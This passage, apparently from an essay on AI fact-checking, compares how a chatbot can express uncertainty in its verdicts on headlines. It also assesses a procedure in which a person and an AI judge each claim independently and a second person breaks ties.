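| Percentage | "There is a 70% chance that this is false." | The number may look more precise than the estimate is. |
| Reason for doubt | "This seems false, but I could not open the state budget." | Readers must guess how much the missing budget matters. |
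| No verdict | "I can't tell whether this is true." | Readers lose a verdict that is right 70% of the time. |

Percentages are the easiest to check for calibration, and a reader can compare them directly with the stakes. But they don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Zhang and colleagues, cited in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, found that people followed high-confidence recommendations more than low-confidence ones but didn't decide any better, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Rechkemmer and Yin, cited in the same paper, found that the accuracy people observed in an AI system affected whether they accepted its recommendations more than its stated confidence did. People who have seen a chatbot get ten headlines right may pay little attention when it reports 60% confidence in its verdict on the eleventh.

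If the chatbot in the worked example said "89% sure" with all 100 verdicts, its calibration would be almost perfect, but the percentage would not help readers tell the strong verdicts from the weak ones. Developers should therefore report discrimination (how well the percentages separate right verdicts from wrong ones) as well as calibration.

Reasons for doubt tell readers what to check. However, Warren and colleagues found that explaining an AI system's uncertainty did not significantly reduce overreliance when the evidence was already on the screen. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, marking uncertainty for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers, but marking it for individual words did not. A single clear statement beside the verdict may therefore be a better warning than shading dozens of words.

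Withholding a verdict prevents the most errors, but Band and colleagues argue that it leaves people without any plausible answer or its likelihood. It also forces the same choice on everyone. If every reader faced the same stakes, a hedge would never be the best option in the worked example, because below the 2.3 threshold it would be better for readers to accept all the weaker verdicts, and above it, none. But stakes differ between readers. Someone settling a bet can accept a 70% verdict, while a parent planning for September can look at the budget. A chatbot rarely has information about the reader's stakes, but stating the probability lets each reader decide whether to accept the verdict.

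A reply could combine three of the forms: "This is probably false (about 70%). I found one article from last year, but I could not open the state budget." The number would make "probably" clearer, and the parent could see from the reason what to check. This combination still needs testing on readers, especially since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer answers raise people's confidence in them.

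### Asking people before they see the verdict

All these forms rely on readers to decide when to follow the AI. Berger and colleagues propose a procedure that avoids this, in which a person and an AI system judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

The researchers simulated this procedure with more than 41,000 existing human judgments from ten datasets, covering subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and news headlines. On average, the procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while independent tiebreakers sided with a correct AI in 71% of disagreements.

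The procedure is less accurate than advice when the AI is wrong. Tiebreakers rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received it as advice. This is probably because the cases that mislead an AI are often hard for people too. Overall, the procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. By these figures, it is more accurate than advice only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time.

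This may explain the weak result for the headlines from DeVerna and colleagues' experiment. The procedure was an estimated 3.0 points more accurate than showing people ChatGPT's fact-checks, but the interval ranges from 4.2 points worse to 9.9 points better. ChatGPT was right about only 52% of the headlines. Berger and colleagues also counted its 15 undecided replies as votes for the wrong answer. A working system could have passed those headlines straight to a second person.

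A much more accurate AI creates a different difficulty. The procedure amounts to a majority vote between two people and the AI. If each person is right with probability *p*, the AI with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, the vote is more accurate than the AI alone only when

(*p*/(1 − *p*))² > *q*/(1 − *q*).

If each person is right 70% of the time, the vote improves on the AI only when *q* is below about 84%. The web-searching chatbots that He and colleagues tested labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, so a vote with two such people would often have made the chatbots' verdicts less accurate. Skilled fact-checkers would do better. If each is right 90% of the time, the vote improves on any AI that is right less than about 99% of the time.

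A parent with a phone usually has no second person to ask. They could still write down their own view before reading the AI's verdict, but if the two differed, they would have to decide which to believe, and the AI's answer would be advice again. The procedure is better suited to a newsroom or a platform that checks claims before publishing a verdict. In the headline data, the first person and ChatGPT disagreed about 48% of the time, so checking 100 headlines would take about 148 human judgments.
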